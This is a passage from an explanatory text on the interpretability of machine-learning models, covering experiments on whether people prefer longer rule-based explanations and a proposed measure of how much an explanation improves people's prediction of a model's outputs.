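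The project collected 2,958 judgments from 390 participants across five experiments. The table covers the experiment on length, which had 1,002 judgments from 258 people. Kendall's $\tau$ is a rank correlation between −1 and 1, and positive values mean people preferred longer rules.

| Subject | Judgments | Kendall's $\tau$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Quality of living | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
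| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Films | 160 | −0.01 | 0.84 |

People preferred longer rules in two subjects and showed no clear preference in the others. This may be because they misread "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one of the two, so a rule with more conditions can seem to cover more cases. When the researchers added screening questions about the meaning of "and", the preference disappeared for cities ($\tau=-0.03$) but remained for mushrooms ($\tau=0.28$). The extra questions also excluded many more people. For mushrooms, 44 per cent failed the initial quiz, up from 13 per cent, so the remaining participants may have been more careful in general.

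People may also prefer longer rules because they put too much trust in small samples. In one pair of rules about films, the shorter rule was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52 per cent, and the longer one for 29 of 55, or 53 per cent. A difference of one percentage point means little with only 55 films. Participants who saw such figures still tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage ($\tau=0.24$), and the number of films had no significant effect. Longer rules often fit a smaller group of cases more closely, so this habit can lead people to prefer them.

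A better reason to want a longer explanation is that a short one can leave out relevant features. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but it omits the animal's size, ears and tusks. A sparse final layer gives the same kind of explanation because it drops concepts that are largely redundant. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred an explanation that showed the weights of all the attributes, sorted into those for and against the diagnosis.

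Familiarity with the subject may also matter. In a 2011 study that Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss, 100 students compared models of two datasets. They found larger models easier to understand for data about labour, a subject they probably knew, and smaller models easier for data about contact lenses. The best length for a bird classifier may therefore be different for an ornithologist than for a beginner.

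A convincing explanation can still be a poor account of the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice, using concept labels from two collections of photographs. The first explanation of "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while the second included a plaything and a road. The first explanation sounds much better, but the model was the same, so the difference came from the photographs and labels.

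They also found that networks often learn a class more easily than the concepts that supposedly explain it. "Bathroom" was easier to learn than any of the five main concepts in its explanation (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door). If a model recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it probably doesn't identify a bathroom by finding a bathtub first, even though an explanation that mentions bathtubs would sound reasonable to most people.

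### Comparing a person's inferences with the model's

We could define interpretability by how well a person's inferences match what the model does, instead of counting terms or asking people what they prefer. Under Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition, a model's comprehensibility depends on how many mistakes people make when they apply it to new cases. They compare this to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's view that understanding a text means being able to draw valid conclusions from it.

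A simple version measures how much an explanation improves agreement:

$$G=\Pr\big(h_E(x)=f(x)\big)-\Pr\big(h_0(x)=f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for an input $x$, $h_E(x)$ is the person's prediction of that output with the explanation, and $h_0(x)$ is their prediction without it. The subtraction matters because people can often predict an accurate model's output from their own knowledge. If an ornithologist and a bird classifier each identify 90 per cent of birds correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on at least 81 per cent of birds without any explanation. Wong and colleagues dealt with this by hiding the name of the class, and Slack and colleagues by using invented data.

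This measure can detect problems that a count misses. In the earlier example of leakage, the count was low because the exact value of "red crown" identified each of three red-crowned species. But a person given this short explanation would know only that the bird has a red crown, so they would have to guess among the three species and would match the model a third of the time.

The measure also distinguishes applying a rule from discovering it. Parity was hard to learn in the category-learning experiments, but someone who has been told the rule can apply it by counting features.

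The result depends on which inputs the test includes. In the apartment experiments, people who couldn't see the weights seemed to assume that the model would allow for the unusual layouts, so they underestimated the price it would predict. A test with only ordinary apartments would miss this misunderstanding. The result also depends on the question. Slack and colleagues' participants predicted the neural network's output slightly better than chance on the first input, but not clearly better than chance after a small change to that input.

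Someone who predicts a model's output perfectly may still accept its mistakes, as some participants did with the three-bathroom apartment. Helping people understand a model and helping them correct it are separate aims, and an experiment should measure both.

Agreement on outputs also doesn't show that a person understands how the model reaches them. In the Dallas example, a person can predict "Austin" without knowing that the model first identifies Texas. To test this, we could ask the person what the model would answer if a researcher replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones. Someone who knows about the intermediate step would expect Sacramento, while someone who doesn't would still expect Austin.
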